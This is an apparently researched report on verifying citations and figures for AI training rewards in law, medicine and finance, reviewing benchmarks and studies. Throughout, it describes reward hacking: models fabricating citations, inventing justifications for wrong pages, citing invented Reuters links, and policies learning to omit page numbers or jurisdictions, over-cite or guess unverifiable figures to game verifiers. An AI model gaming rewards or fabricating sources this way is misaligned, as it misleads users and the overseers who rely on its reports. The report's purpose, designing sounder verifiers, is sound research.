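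Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to this lack of page numbers, but it is probably only part of the explanation. Only 19.9% of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, yet Gemini missed 81% of the wrong pages and Claude Code missed 96%. The agents must often have had a copy with page numbers and either not checked them or not noticed the error.

GPT-5 also reached the limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of the texts, which accounts for 37% of the errors it missed. It wasted some steps by repeating the same lookup for the same citation, which it did in 39.7% of the texts.

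In a training reward, citing the wrong page is a minor error compared with inventing a ruling. A developer could score the page number separately and exclude that score when the free copy has no page numbers. Otherwise, a strict verifier would penalise the policy for giving a precise reference, and the policy could avoid this by omitting the page number. Courts want page numbers, and one Ohio federal court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without them.

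### A study that excluded unverifiable sources

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) left out state courts because CourtListener's coverage of their unreported decisions is incomplete, and a case that Naboulsi had invented for a question might have matched a real one. The study put 900 questions about federal case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models and checked the 40,840 citations in their answers. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers.

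The study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. When the prompt asked for citations, the share of the further-trained models' answers that contained a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Naboulsi concludes that this may be reward hacking but that the study doesn't prove it, since a model that was only following the request would behave the same way. In a related experiment, a scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the further-trained model's answer higher in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because it had more citations. Training with a reward that doesn't depend on whether sources exist could therefore lead a model to fabricate them.

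If CourtListener could not match a legal citation, Naboulsi's program recorded it as unverifiable, not fabricated. A language model with web search then checked these citations. Naboulsi excluded an answer from the main analysis if all its citations were still unverifiable. This removed 3.90% of the legal answers with citations, compared with 0.10% in medicine and 0.03% in science.

Missing coverage is a more likely cause of the difference than blocked access. The academic indexes don't cover American case law, which leaves the program with only CourtListener. In a second check of 6,852 citations, Naboulsi counted how often the web-searching model reported that a site had blocked it. This happened for 6 of 573 legal citations and 27 of 2,786 medical ones, about 1% in both fields. The legal count is too small for a reliable rate, and the model may not have reported every refusal.

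Excluding answers can bias a result in either direction. Suppose half of the remaining legal answers contain a fabricated citation. The true share is lower than 50% if every excluded answer cited only real but unreachable cases, and higher if every excluded answer cited invented ones. With 3.90% of answers excluded, the true share must be between 48% and 52%, so the possible bias is small. Naboulsi's earlier pilot, which had no web-searching model, excluded 64% to 91% of legal answers, depending on the prompt. If 80% of answers are excluded and half of the rest contain a fabrication, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

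Uneven exclusions are also a problem for comparisons between models. For questions about little-known cases, the excluded share fell from 7.8% for base models to 5.6% for the fully trained ones. Naboulsi therefore repeated the analysis with every unverifiable citation counted as fabricated, and the main conclusions held. This check is useful, but it tests only one extreme, and the other would be to count all of those citations as real.

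The web search reduced the exclusions, but it may have caused the study to undercount fabricated legal citations. The model that did the searching had no access to CourtListener and often stopped after one search. It judged 57% of the legal citations it examined to be real, compared with 34% in science and 27% in medicine. Naboulsi suspects that one search can confirm that a case of that name exists without confirming that the volume and page belong to it. In LePhantomCite, the weaker models made the opposite mistake and treated a missing record as proof that the case was invented.

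### A deposit rule that changes at the state line

A verifier can find a genuine, current and official source and still reach the wrong verdict because the source applies in another jurisdiction. For example, landlords must return deposits within 14 days in New York and 21 days in California. Suppose a tenant in New York asks how soon the landlord must return the deposit, and the model outputs, "Your landlord must return the deposit within 14 days." The verifier turns this into the atomic claim "A landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 14 days", which loses the connection to New York. The table shows the verdict for each page that the search might return.

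| Claim | New York page found | California page found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (right for this tenant) | Supported | Refuted |
| 21 days (wrong for this tenant) | Refuted | Supported |

Both verdicts based on the California page are wrong. As with an outdated guideline, neither default helps, because neither claim is left unresolved. With Demir's missing holdings, "none" was still a possible answer, but here the evidence seems to settle the question.

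Training can teach the policy the more prominent rule instead of the correct one. If the search returns the California page for 60% of New York questions, the wrong answer scores an average of 0.6 on this claim and the right answer scores 0.4. The policy then learns to tell New York tenants that they must wait 21 days. More searches with the same words won't help, because they will keep returning the same popular pages.

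The best place to fix this is the step that splits the answer into claims. The verifier already replaces pronouns with nouns, and it can add the state from the user's question in the same way. A page about California is irrelevant to the claim "In New York, a landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 14 days", so a careful judge would keep searching or leave the claim unresolved, and the default would apply again.

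If only some claims name a state, a strict default would then reward a policy for leaving the state out. A claim that begins "In New York" gets no credit when the search misses the New York page, but the same claim without the state can get full credit from a page for any state with the same limit. The developer can remove this advantage by adding the state to every claim before the search, even if the policy left it out.

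Federal law can also vary by place. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) explains that the appeals courts often have the final word within their own territories. The Supreme Court can't resolve every disagreement between them, because it decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, while the regional appeals courts decide more than 24,000 appeals a year. A statement about federal law may therefore be right in Boston and wrong in San Francisco. In *Jones v. Gelb*, the First Circuit, which covers Boston, supported its ruling with decisions from three other circuits. Before that ruling, a verifier could have found those decisions and marked the rule as settled law in Boston, where they did not bind the courts.

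When the user doesn't say where the problem arose, the right answer in the deposit example is that the limit depends on the state, perhaps with a few examples. A verifier can check this by looking up the limit in each state the answer names. It should not give full credit to an answer that states one limit for the whole country, even if the first page it finds gives that limit.

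## Licensed legal and medical databases, and the errors that remain

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested whether access to a paid legal database stops a language model from making things up. Following a plan they had registered in advance, they put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which publish the Lexis and Westlaw databases. These tools search the publisher's collection and write an answer from what they find. Some were ordinary legal research questions, while others concerned a single jurisdiction, asked for facts about a case or rested on a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

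Demir reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although their makers had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. In a separate study with different questions, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. Both publishers have since rebuilt their tools on newer models, so the tools' rates describe earlier versions.

The Stanford definition covers both errors of access, where the system can't open the source that would settle the claim, and errors of reading, where it has the source but misjudges it. A licence can fix only errors of access.

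### What a licence adds

The subscription databases Westlaw and Lexis include many of the unpublished decisions that CourtListener could not look up. They also show where each page of the printed reporter begins, so a verifier can check page citations.

The most valuable addition is probably the citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and marks those that overruled, reversed or criticised it. Without one, a verifier can read an opinion correctly and still accept a rule that a higher court has since abandoned. As with Shah's incomplete lists of replaced standards, a case with no warning isn't necessarily still good law, because the editors may not have processed the latest decisions.

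In medicine, journal subscriptions provide the full papers behind the abstracts. Hospitals also subscribe to point-of-care references such as UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice, whose editors summarise the evidence on each condition and keep the summary up to date. One page can settle a treatment claim that would otherwise require reading dozens of papers.

### Errors with the cited page in the prompt

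Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed the access problem by putting the cited page into the prompt. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. Verma left some citations intact and altered others by substituting a different case or changing only the page. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the statement. The table shows results for five of them on court opinions, and the last two columns are for a stricter prompt.

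| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong page caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
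| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Across all fourteen configurations and both kinds of document, the models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. They caught 74% to 93% when the substitute was another case cited nearby in the same opinion. They caught only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Missing page numbers explained some of the missed page errors in LePhantomCite, but here the models missed many even though they had the page.

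One opinion quoted the words "statements must be analyzed in context" from a ruling about Donald Trump's casinos. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation with the false explanation that the page "explicitly says" something similar. About two thirds of GPT-5's misses included an invented justification like this.

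Catching many of these errors doesn't require a language model. In 92% of GPT-5's misses that involved a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. A program could first search the page for the quoted words, allowing for scanning errors and for the changes that lawyers mark with brackets, and leave only paraphrases to the language model.

Some of the misses may not be errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

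In the stricter prompt, Verma told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. Verma concludes that this made the models more likely to flag any citation, but no better at telling wrong citations from valid ones. The results for court opinions are somewhat better than that, since in 13 of the 14 configurations the share of wrong pages caught rose by more percentage points than the share of valid citations flagged.

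That difference matters in training. Suppose an accepted citation gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. With the original prompt, GPT-5 gives the right page an average reward of 0.88 and the wrong page 0.45, a gap of 0.44 before rounding. The stricter prompt widens the gap to 0.52, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to find the right page. A lawyer checking a brief with few wrong pages might still prefer the original prompt, because it raises fewer false alarms.

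### Real cases cited for the wrong point

Errors of this kind are common in real filings. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers court matters in which someone relied on false AI output. When Demir cited it in October 2026, it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters (42%), a filing cited a real authority for a claim the authority does not support.

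In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case famous for ChatGPT's invented decisions, Charlotin counts seven misrepresented cases and one false quotation as well as ten fabricated cases. Pfefferkorn notes that Charlotin's database also includes reliance on overturned cases. A citator would catch many of those.

The database records only errors that courts noticed, so it can't give an error rate for any tool. It probably understates misuse of real cases, because an opponent can discover an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to find the misuse. Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of decisions had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter.

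Paid tools appear in these records too. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a 2025 Colorado case, the lawyers used Westlaw's AI and six other tools. Charlotin lists four fabricated cases, two false quotations and five misrepresented cases, but doesn't say which tool produced each error. According to Demir, in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

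### How Thomson Reuters trained a model on its own sources

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, so it can train on material that other developers would have to license. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a large and a small model that the company built from Alibaba's open Qwen models. The company first trained them to follow a public statement of values, then trained them on 200 billion tokens. About a third of the tokens came directly from company documents such as court decisions, statutes, practice guides and news, another third came from rewritten versions of those documents, and the rest was general text to preserve the models' other skills. In the last stages, the models learned to search the company's databases and write research reports.

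When the researchers gave several models a Reuters search tool, every model sometimes answered from memory instead of searching and cited invented Reuters links, typically seven per report. The researchers therefore trained the large model on pairs of responses in which the preferred one included a search before the answer.

They also found that a summary can add things that aren't in its source. One model summarised an English court notice on lay helpers, who assist people without a lawyer. It wrote that courts may let these helpers speak in "exceptional circumstances", where a more accurate summary had "certain circumstances". It also wrongly described the notice as citing a particular case.

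The factuality reward splits a report into atomic claims. A judge compares each claim with the documents cited in the same paragraph, and the reward is the average of these scores:

| Judge's finding | Score |
|---|---|
| The cited source supports the claim | 1.0 |
| It supports part of the claim | 0.5 |
| The paragraph has no citation, or none of its sources supports the claim | 0.1 |
| The cited source is irrelevant | 0.05 |
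| The cited source contradicts the claim | 0.0 |

A claim without support of its own still earns 1.0 if it follows from claims the judge has already verified. Other rewards depend on whether each cited authority exists in the database, whether the written citation and its link lead to the same document, and whether the report avoids repeatedly citing one easy source.

This is close to a strict default, since an unsupported claim earns only 0.1 more than a contradicted one. Strictness is easier to justify here than with open-web search because the policy and the verifier use the same databases. If the verifier finds no support, the policy has usually failed to cite a suitable document. The reward still penalises a true claim whose evidence is outside the company's collection.

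The weights also encourage the policy to cite something. If a citation is either fully supportive or irrelevant, adding it to an uncited claim raises the expected reward whenever the chance of support is above about 5%. The small model learned to cite almost everything, and uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1% during the first stage of reinforcement learning. Supported claims rose from 47% to 65% and claims with irrelevant citations fell from 19% to 14%, so the model was not attaching citations at random. The share of contradicted claims rose temporarily to 9% but ended close to where it started.

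### What improved

Chen, Parker and colleagues tested the models on 53 legal and 48 tax research questions written by experts. In the next table, factuality is the share of claims that the cited sources support, with half credit for partial support. Completeness measures how much of the experts' checklist a report covers.

| Model and measure | Original Qwen | After values training | Final Thomson |
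|---|---|---|---|
| Large, legal factuality | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Large, legal completeness | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Large, tax factuality | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Large, tax completeness | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Small, legal factuality | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Small, legal completeness | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Small, tax factuality | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Small, tax completeness | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

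The researchers emphasise the large model's rise in legal factuality from 0.71 to 0.83. This recovers only part of the factuality lost in values training and leaves the model slightly below the original Qwen model. Its gain over Qwen is in completeness.

The small model ended above its starting point in factuality, by a wide margin in tax. According to a footnote in the paper, only the small model received the factuality and citation rewards, which would fit this pattern. However, the two models also differed in other parts of their training. The test also counts supported claims in much the same way as the reward, so the small model may partly have learned to satisfy the judge.

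One result is worrying for citation checking, because a citator's warning that a case is no longer good law helps only if the model acts on it. A combined robustness score measures whether a model notices missing facts in a legal question and whether it refuses when the user tells it to rely on an overruled precedent. The large model improved on missing facts, from 52.7 to 57.9, but its combined score fell from 66.7 to 60.3. Its score on overruled precedents must therefore have fallen, from roughly 81 to 63 if the combined score is a simple average. The combined score was lowest after the values training, at 42.2, and the later stages recovered most of the loss.

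The company also ran a blind comparison, a more recent test of licensed sources than the Stanford study. Thirty-five attorney editors wrote their own questions and compared Thomson with GPT and Claude models. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models had access to the web. On 2,009 legal tasks, the editors preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the other model, and preferred the other model in 26% to 33%.

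Thomson's advantage was mainly in completeness, where it led by 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and usefulness, where it led by 6 to 9. Its average for legal soundness ranged from 1.2 points below a rival's to 2.4 points above. The editors gave one overall rating for soundness and did not score each claim, so the study doesn't provide a hallucination rate comparable to Stanford's. The results suggest that licensed sources helped the model find more of the relevant law without making its answers much sounder.

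To isolate the effect of the sources, the company compared the full system with a version that could search only news. The editors preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the news-only version on 24%. The full system also had more detailed instructions, so the databases may not explain the whole difference.

### A clinical reference as the answer key

Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google, working with the publisher BMJ, used a licensed reference to define the right answer. They turned 436 BMJ Best Practice articles into patient cases. A language model graded each proposed care plan on four levels, from acceptable to a major deviation such as an unsafe dose. It matched physicians' grades for 89% of 200 AI-written plans, but the researchers had tuned it on those same plans, so it may do worse on new ones.

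On the main set of 3,200 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an acceptable plan 83.1% of the time without documents. Web search combined with merging four drafts raised the rate to 84.6%, and giving the model the exact section of the reference raised it to 96.2%. Some of that last gain arises because the grading criteria come from the same reference.

The models had trouble with reading here too. Every model did worse when given the full article than when given just the relevant section, probably because the article also covers patients with other conditions or at other stages of treatment. Choosing the right article was harder when the diagnosis was unknown. Gemini included it among up to five choices for 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of cases that asked what the patient might have.

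The physicians' results show a risk of using such a key as a reward. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for the 200 cases, and the grader rated only 50.5% of them acceptable, although just 2.0% contained a major deviation. Many cases fell outside routine primary care, and doctors often write short plans and order tests in stages. The grader penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, so a policy trained with full credit for acceptable plans could learn to list every test and referral. A developer could reduce this incentive by deducting a little for a minor omission, a lot for a dangerous drug, and something for unnecessary tests.

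BMJ Best Practice also gives expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or conflicting, which is useful to a doctor who has to decide today. But a verifier would mark a claim that matches the opinion as supported, even though the research leaves it unresolved. A better verdict would be "BMJ Best Practice recommends this", with the strength of the evidence where the reference gives it.

### What licences and copyright allow

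Anyone may copy the text of an American court opinion, but legal publishers add their own material. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of each legal point in a decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search engine, asked to license Westlaw's content, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought training material that a contractor had prepared using the headnotes.

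In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The judge rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence, largely because Ross aimed to compete with Westlaw. Ross's product was not generative AI, and Ross appealed, so the ruling does not settle whether training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. In June 2025, two judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, on the facts before them. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies.

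Publishers generally argue that training requires a licence, because an AI product can replace the work it learned from and because they could sell training rights. Developers such as OpenAI and Meta argue that a model learns patterns from text and does not substitute for it. Chen and Parker's team at Thomson Reuters presents private data as a competitive advantage that its owner should keep control of. That gives a publisher with its own model little reason to license the same data to rivals.

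None of these rulings concerned licensed text that a developer uses only to score answers. Such a developer might have a stronger defence than Ross, since the policy never receives the text, and a verdict such as "this case was overruled" states a fact that no one can copyright. But the verifier still has to copy the text to process it, and the resulting model may compete with the publisher. A contract can forbid the use even where copyright law would allow it. Ordinary subscriptions are for human readers and often restrict bulk downloads and automated access.

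Licences also limit outside checking. Under their agreement with BMJ, Bergamaschi and colleagues cannot currently release the articles or the patient cases based on them. Others can use the published prompts and methods to repeat the process with a different reference, but they can't examine most of the original cases. A developer negotiating a licence for training should ask for permission to run automated queries, store copies, train on the verdicts, and show outside reviewers a sample of disputed verdicts with the source passages.

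## Financial figures held in proprietary databases

An answer about a company often mixes public figures with figures that only subscribers can check. Revenue appears in the company's filings, while the consensus estimate, the average of analysts' earnings forecasts, usually requires a licence. Finding no source is stronger evidence against a revenue figure than against a consensus estimate, so a verifier needs to distinguish between the two kinds of figure.

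### Which figures anyone can check

| Figure | Main source | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, earnings or debt of a listed US company | Filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Free |
| Share price | Stock exchanges | Usually free after a short delay |
| Consensus estimate | Vendors such as Bloomberg, FactSet and LSEG | Mostly licensed, though news reports repeat some figures |
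| Corporate bond price | Dealers and data vendors | Some US trades are free to view, but bulk data is licensed |
| Accounts of a private company | The company, or a vendor's estimate | Rarely public in the US, but public in some countries, including the UK |

Filings are the easiest to check because American companies tag their figures in XBRL, a format that records what each figure measures, its period and its unit. A program can therefore fetch a figure without interpreting the text around it.

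Share prices need more care because companies sometimes split their shares. A page from 2021 may correctly list Amazon's share price as about $3,400, but Amazon has since split each share into 20. A program has to divide the old price by 20 before comparing it with a current price.

A consensus estimate depends on which forecasters the vendor includes. According to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), Bloomberg draws on about 1,600 forecasters for its consensus on economic data releases and gets around 80 estimates for the most widely followed figures. It publishes each forecaster's name, firm and estimate, but not the data behind the estimate.

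Two vendors can also disagree about whether a company beat expectations. Suppose one vendor has forecasts of $1.00, $1.02 and $1.04 per share, which average $1.02. Another vendor has the same three and a fourth of $1.10, which raises the average to $1.04. A company that earns $1.03 per share beats the first average but misses the second.

### Two correct price-earnings ratios for one share

The same problem arises with freely available figures. A price-earnings ratio divides a company's share price by its yearly earnings per share. Suppose a share costs 120 and the company reports earnings of 4 per share under the accounting rules, which gives a ratio of 30. The company also publishes adjusted earnings of 5 per share, which leave out the one-time cost of closing a factory and give a ratio of 24.

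Two web pages can give different price-earnings ratios for the same company and both be right. A verifier that finds only one of them would support or refute the claim "The price-earnings ratio is 24" depending on which page it found. A third page might give a ratio of 20, calculated from forecast earnings of 6, which a verifier can check only if it has the forecast.

The verifier can avoid this error by recalculating the ratio from the price and the company's published earnings. It should then return a verdict such as "supported on adjusted earnings". But it should not accept a match with just any definition, because the more definitions it tries, the more likely a wrong figure is to match one by chance.

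An answer is better still if it names the basis itself. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its grading of a question about Nvidia. An answer that cites Nvidia's actual ratio must give the date and specify which earnings it uses. Presenting a ratio as a current fact with neither a date nor a basis can lose the answer 12 points out of 100.

### One judge that was both too lenient and too strict

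*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested financial verifiers on five sets of answers. The baseline was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted or rejected each answer. The judge accepted 120 of 190 wrong answers from AI agents that had researched questions about companies. It also rejected 333 of 483 correct answers on FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company reports.

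| Set of answers | What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | The agent's full record, including tool results | 155 of 167 (93%) | 120 of 190 (63%) |
| XBRLFiling | Part of a filing, with the requested total removed | 254 of 501 (51%) | 4 of 96 (4%) |
| FinanceBench | Passages from filings | 23 of 45 (51%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
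| TAT-QA | A table and paragraphs | 203 of 541 (38%) | 15 of 54 (28%) |
| FinQA | A table and text | 150 of 483 (31%) | 26 of 93 (28%) |

The table leaves out answers that contained no usable number.

The gap between the last two columns matters most for training. On FinQA it is only 3 percentage points, so a policy would receive almost the same average reward for wrong answers as for correct ones. About 85% of the FinQA answers the judge accepted were correct, but this precision is high mainly because 84% of all the answers it judged were correct.

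The judge was the same model throughout, so a change of model can't explain the reversal, but the evidence and the prompt both changed. On the agent tasks, the judge read the agent's searches, tool results and reasoning, but could not open the filing tables that the agent had searched. On FinQA, it had only the question, the table and text, and the answer, and was prompted to judge from the evidence alone. Guan and colleagues did not test which change mattered.

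The agent's record probably made wrong answers look well supported. One agent looked up the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. A judge reading that record would see a real table with matching numbers and might not realize that the agent needed a different one. In 145 of the 190 wrong answers, the main problem was missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, while only two were mainly arithmetic or sign errors.

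On FinQA, the correct answer is often the result of a calculation and doesn't appear in the evidence. A judge that looks for the number in the text, or gets the calculation wrong, will reject it. To test this explanation, researchers could add the calculation steps to the FinQA answers and remove the agents' reasoning from the other set.

The prompt alone doesn't determine which way a judge leans. The prompt came from *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), whose own judge accepted about 580 of 600 XBRLFiling answers by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, including 456 wrong ones. The judge accepted only one wrong answer from GPT-5.5 on the same questions, but GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors, and the judging model may also have differed.

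### Checks that use the filed figures

FinVerify replaces the judge's overall impression with separate checks. A language model first identifies the figures in an answer, with their periods and units, and quotes the evidence for each. A program discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence. It then checks up to five things: whether the information was available by the relevant date, the source supports the numbers, the numbers are comparable, the arithmetic is right, and the answer uses the right formula. It accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves an error, and otherwise abstains.

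One answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million, the sum of four items in the excerpt. The program rejected it because the formula in the company's filing also includes $4,804 million of inventory, for a total of $13,750 million.

On XBRLFiling, where most questions can be answered from the filings, FinVerify accepted 97% of the correct answers and one of the 96 wrong ones. A developer can get this accuracy without buying any data.

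On the agent tasks, 77% of the answers FinVerify accepted were correct, compared with 56% for the judge. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because FinVerify accepted only 41% of the correct answers, along with 11% of the wrong ones. That gap of 30 percentage points is the same as the judge's, so the two would separate correct from wrong answers about equally well if abstentions counted as rejections. Excluding FinVerify's 67 abstentions would widen its gap to 38 points.

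Even this comparison favours FinVerify, because Guan and colleagues designed its checks after studying the same 190 wrong answers and gave it filing tables that the judge did not have.

A verifier can abstain even when the data it needs is available. VeriFin, the earlier system on which FinVerify builds, accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of 18 tests, but in one of them it abstained on 20% of GPT-5.5's answers. Hall and colleagues reviewed VeriFin's abstentions and found several cases where the source contained the necessary values but the program had failed to connect them to the question. VeriFin also rejected some correct answers, including a figure for 2025 that it compared with data for 2026.

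### Reference answers built partly from Bloomberg data

Researchers can use a proprietary database to write an answer key even when the agents they test have no access to the database. Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2025) did this in *FINDEEPRESEARCH* for reports on 64 listed companies in eight markets. They collected accounts, prices and news from Bloomberg, public finance sites and other data services. Language models drafted the reference reports, and financial experts checked them in two rounds.

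For critical data such as accounts, ratios and prices, the researchers required two independent sources to agree, and experts settled any differences. This catches copying errors, but it can also remove legitimate differences. If one source gives a price-earnings ratio of 30 and another gives 24 because they calculate it on different bases, the experts have to choose one for the answer key. An agent that reports the other would be marked wrong unless the grader allows for the different basis.

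The agents searched the web, and the best one, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 37.9 out of 100 overall. No system scored above 17.0 on the market performance section, which covers share prices, reactions to news and price-earnings ratios. The best score was above 50 on four of the other five sections.

One measure in that section was a share's annualized volatility, or how much its price moves over a year. The reference value was 17.40%, but GPT-5 with search answered "N/A" and o3-deep-research answered 20.10%. The calculation requires a year of daily prices, adjusted for events such as splits, and Zhu and colleagues found that the systems had difficulty obtaining precise price histories of this kind.

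The researchers also attribute the agents' failures to the need to combine accounts, prices, news and exchange rates. They did not give the agents the Bloomberg data, so the study can't show how much of the failure was due to lack of access. Some of the tested systems are also more than a year old.

If used as a reward, this scoring would encourage guessing. "N/A" and 20.10% both score zero, so a policy that can't find the prices isn't penalized for inventing a figure and would occasionally be rewarded for a lucky guess.

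### Grading the date and the source

FinSearchComp, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether agents can find current figures, look up historical ones and carry out longer investigations. Its 635 questions also require agents to distinguish carefully between financial definitions, according to the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026). The benchmark grades each final answer only as right or wrong. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinFIRST* that such a score can't distinguish a well-sourced answer from a number that happens to match the key.

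Their own benchmark of 123 questions gives separate marks for finding the data, using suitable sources and calculating the answer. One question asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue, using data available on 30 June 2026. Meta's four quarterly figures add up to $85.278 billion, and an industry report puts US social media advertising revenue at $117.70 billion, so the answer is 72.45%. Of the 100 points, 20 are for identifying the two sources, 50 for the figures and 30 for the calculation and final answer.

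For time-sensitive questions, the answer key records the cutoff date, the publication or filing date, the date the experts opened the source, and the source's version. If Meta later restates a quarter, graders can still check an answer against the figures that were current on 30 June. Questions can therefore be reused in training without the outdated answer keys that are a problem in medicine.

Across 15 models, 201 of 1,150 correct answers (17.5%) lacked some of the required evidence. The share ranged from 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The grader saw only the final response, so some models may have found the evidence but left it out. A training reward that required evidence in the final response would teach a model to report its sources, but the verifier would still have to check that the model had read them.

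The best model earned 87.6% of the points, but this is weak evidence of how well models verify claims that depend on licensed data. Wang and colleagues revised or removed questions that were difficult mainly because the evidence was inaccessible, and every source named in a question is public. This keeps the grading fair, but it leaves out the claims for which developers most need to know how a verifier behaves.

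### A correct live price and the wrong company

Access to live data can correct large errors. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral-7B, a small language model, for the current share prices of ten large companies. Without live data, its answers were wrong by an average of 210%. Amazon's live price was $254.21, but the model gave $3,400, which matches the price before the company's stock split. When the prompt included the live quote, the model gave all ten prices exactly.

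The second result measures only whether the model can copy a number, but that is enough to show the missing data caused the error. A larger model would have the same problem, because no training text contains today's price.

The timing of the check matters too. FinVeriQA treats a quote as expired after 60 seconds. A training run may check an answer hours after the model wrote it, so the developer should save the time of the answer and compare the quoted price with the market price at that time. Under the AgenticFinBench rules, "latest" similarly means as of when the agent wrote its response.

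In a separate test, Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their full system two questions, one about Nvidia's revenue and margins and one about the tone of Alphabet's annual report. Both answers described AMD, a different company, because part of the system was still reading a sample file of AMD data and presented that data under the other companies' names.

Both answers passed validation, which checked that every citation number existed and that every figure matched the system's notes. The notes contained the figures, including revenue of $7.10 billion, but for the wrong company. Validation also did not detect that the first answer never mentioned margins. To catch such errors, a program has to compare the company, period and measure as well as the number.

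The researchers then tested a more general problem, in which the verifier uses the same evidence as the model it checks. They changed one figure by 18% or 27% in each of 60 passages from company filings and asked Mistral-7B a question about it. Checking the answers against the altered passages caught 35% of the errors, because the model sometimes gave a figure that wasn't in the altered passage either. Checking them against the original passages caught 77%. The 77% is an upper limit because it assumes the verifier already has the correct source.

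With a reward such as Thomson Reuters', the policy and the verifier use the same databases, so if a database contains a wrong figure, the policy repeats it and the verifier confirms it. For a listed company, the developer can reduce this risk by checking the vendor's figure against the company's filing, which is free.

### When the auditor can't open the source

*AgenticFinBench* explicitly requires its AI auditor to try another source when a page won't open, and to leave the claim unresolved if it finds none. The benchmark contains 230 questions from real users, answered by 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The auditor checks first whether the agent's own record supports each claim, and then whether the claim is true.

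One agent wrote that high-quality commercial property yields 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high. Most sources gave higher yields, but a few deals were close to 5%, so the auditor left the claim unresolved. In another response, the agent wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year. The agent's own data implied a fall of about 17%, so the auditor refuted the claim.

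An agent normally loses 3, 12 or 25 points for a refuted claim, depending on how much the error affects the answer, and none for an unresolved claim. This lenient default is reasonable for comparing agents, because otherwise an agent could lose points for using a database that the auditor can't open.

That may have happened often with two of the agents. The share of unresolved claims without support in the agent's record ranged from 0.7% to 26.0%. Seed-2.1-pro had the highest share, followed by DuMate at 23.4%. Both had tools for Chinese commercial data services, but their records were incomplete, so the auditor could not see everything the services had returned. Kimi K3 used one of the same services but had a fuller record, and only 3.8% of its claims were unresolved.

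Many of the unresolved claims may therefore be accurate figures from a licensed source, but some are probably false. Seed-2.1-pro and DuMate also had the highest rates of unsupported claims that the auditor refuted, at just over 2%, compared with less than 1% for every other agent.

In training, the rule would encourage models to state figures that can't be checked, as lenient defaults usually do. Suppose the penalty for a caught error is 12 points and a figure has a 50% chance of being wrong. The expected penalty is 5.4 points if the figure comes from a public filing and the auditor catches 90% of errors, but only 0.6 points if it is a private company's revenue and the auditor catches 10%.

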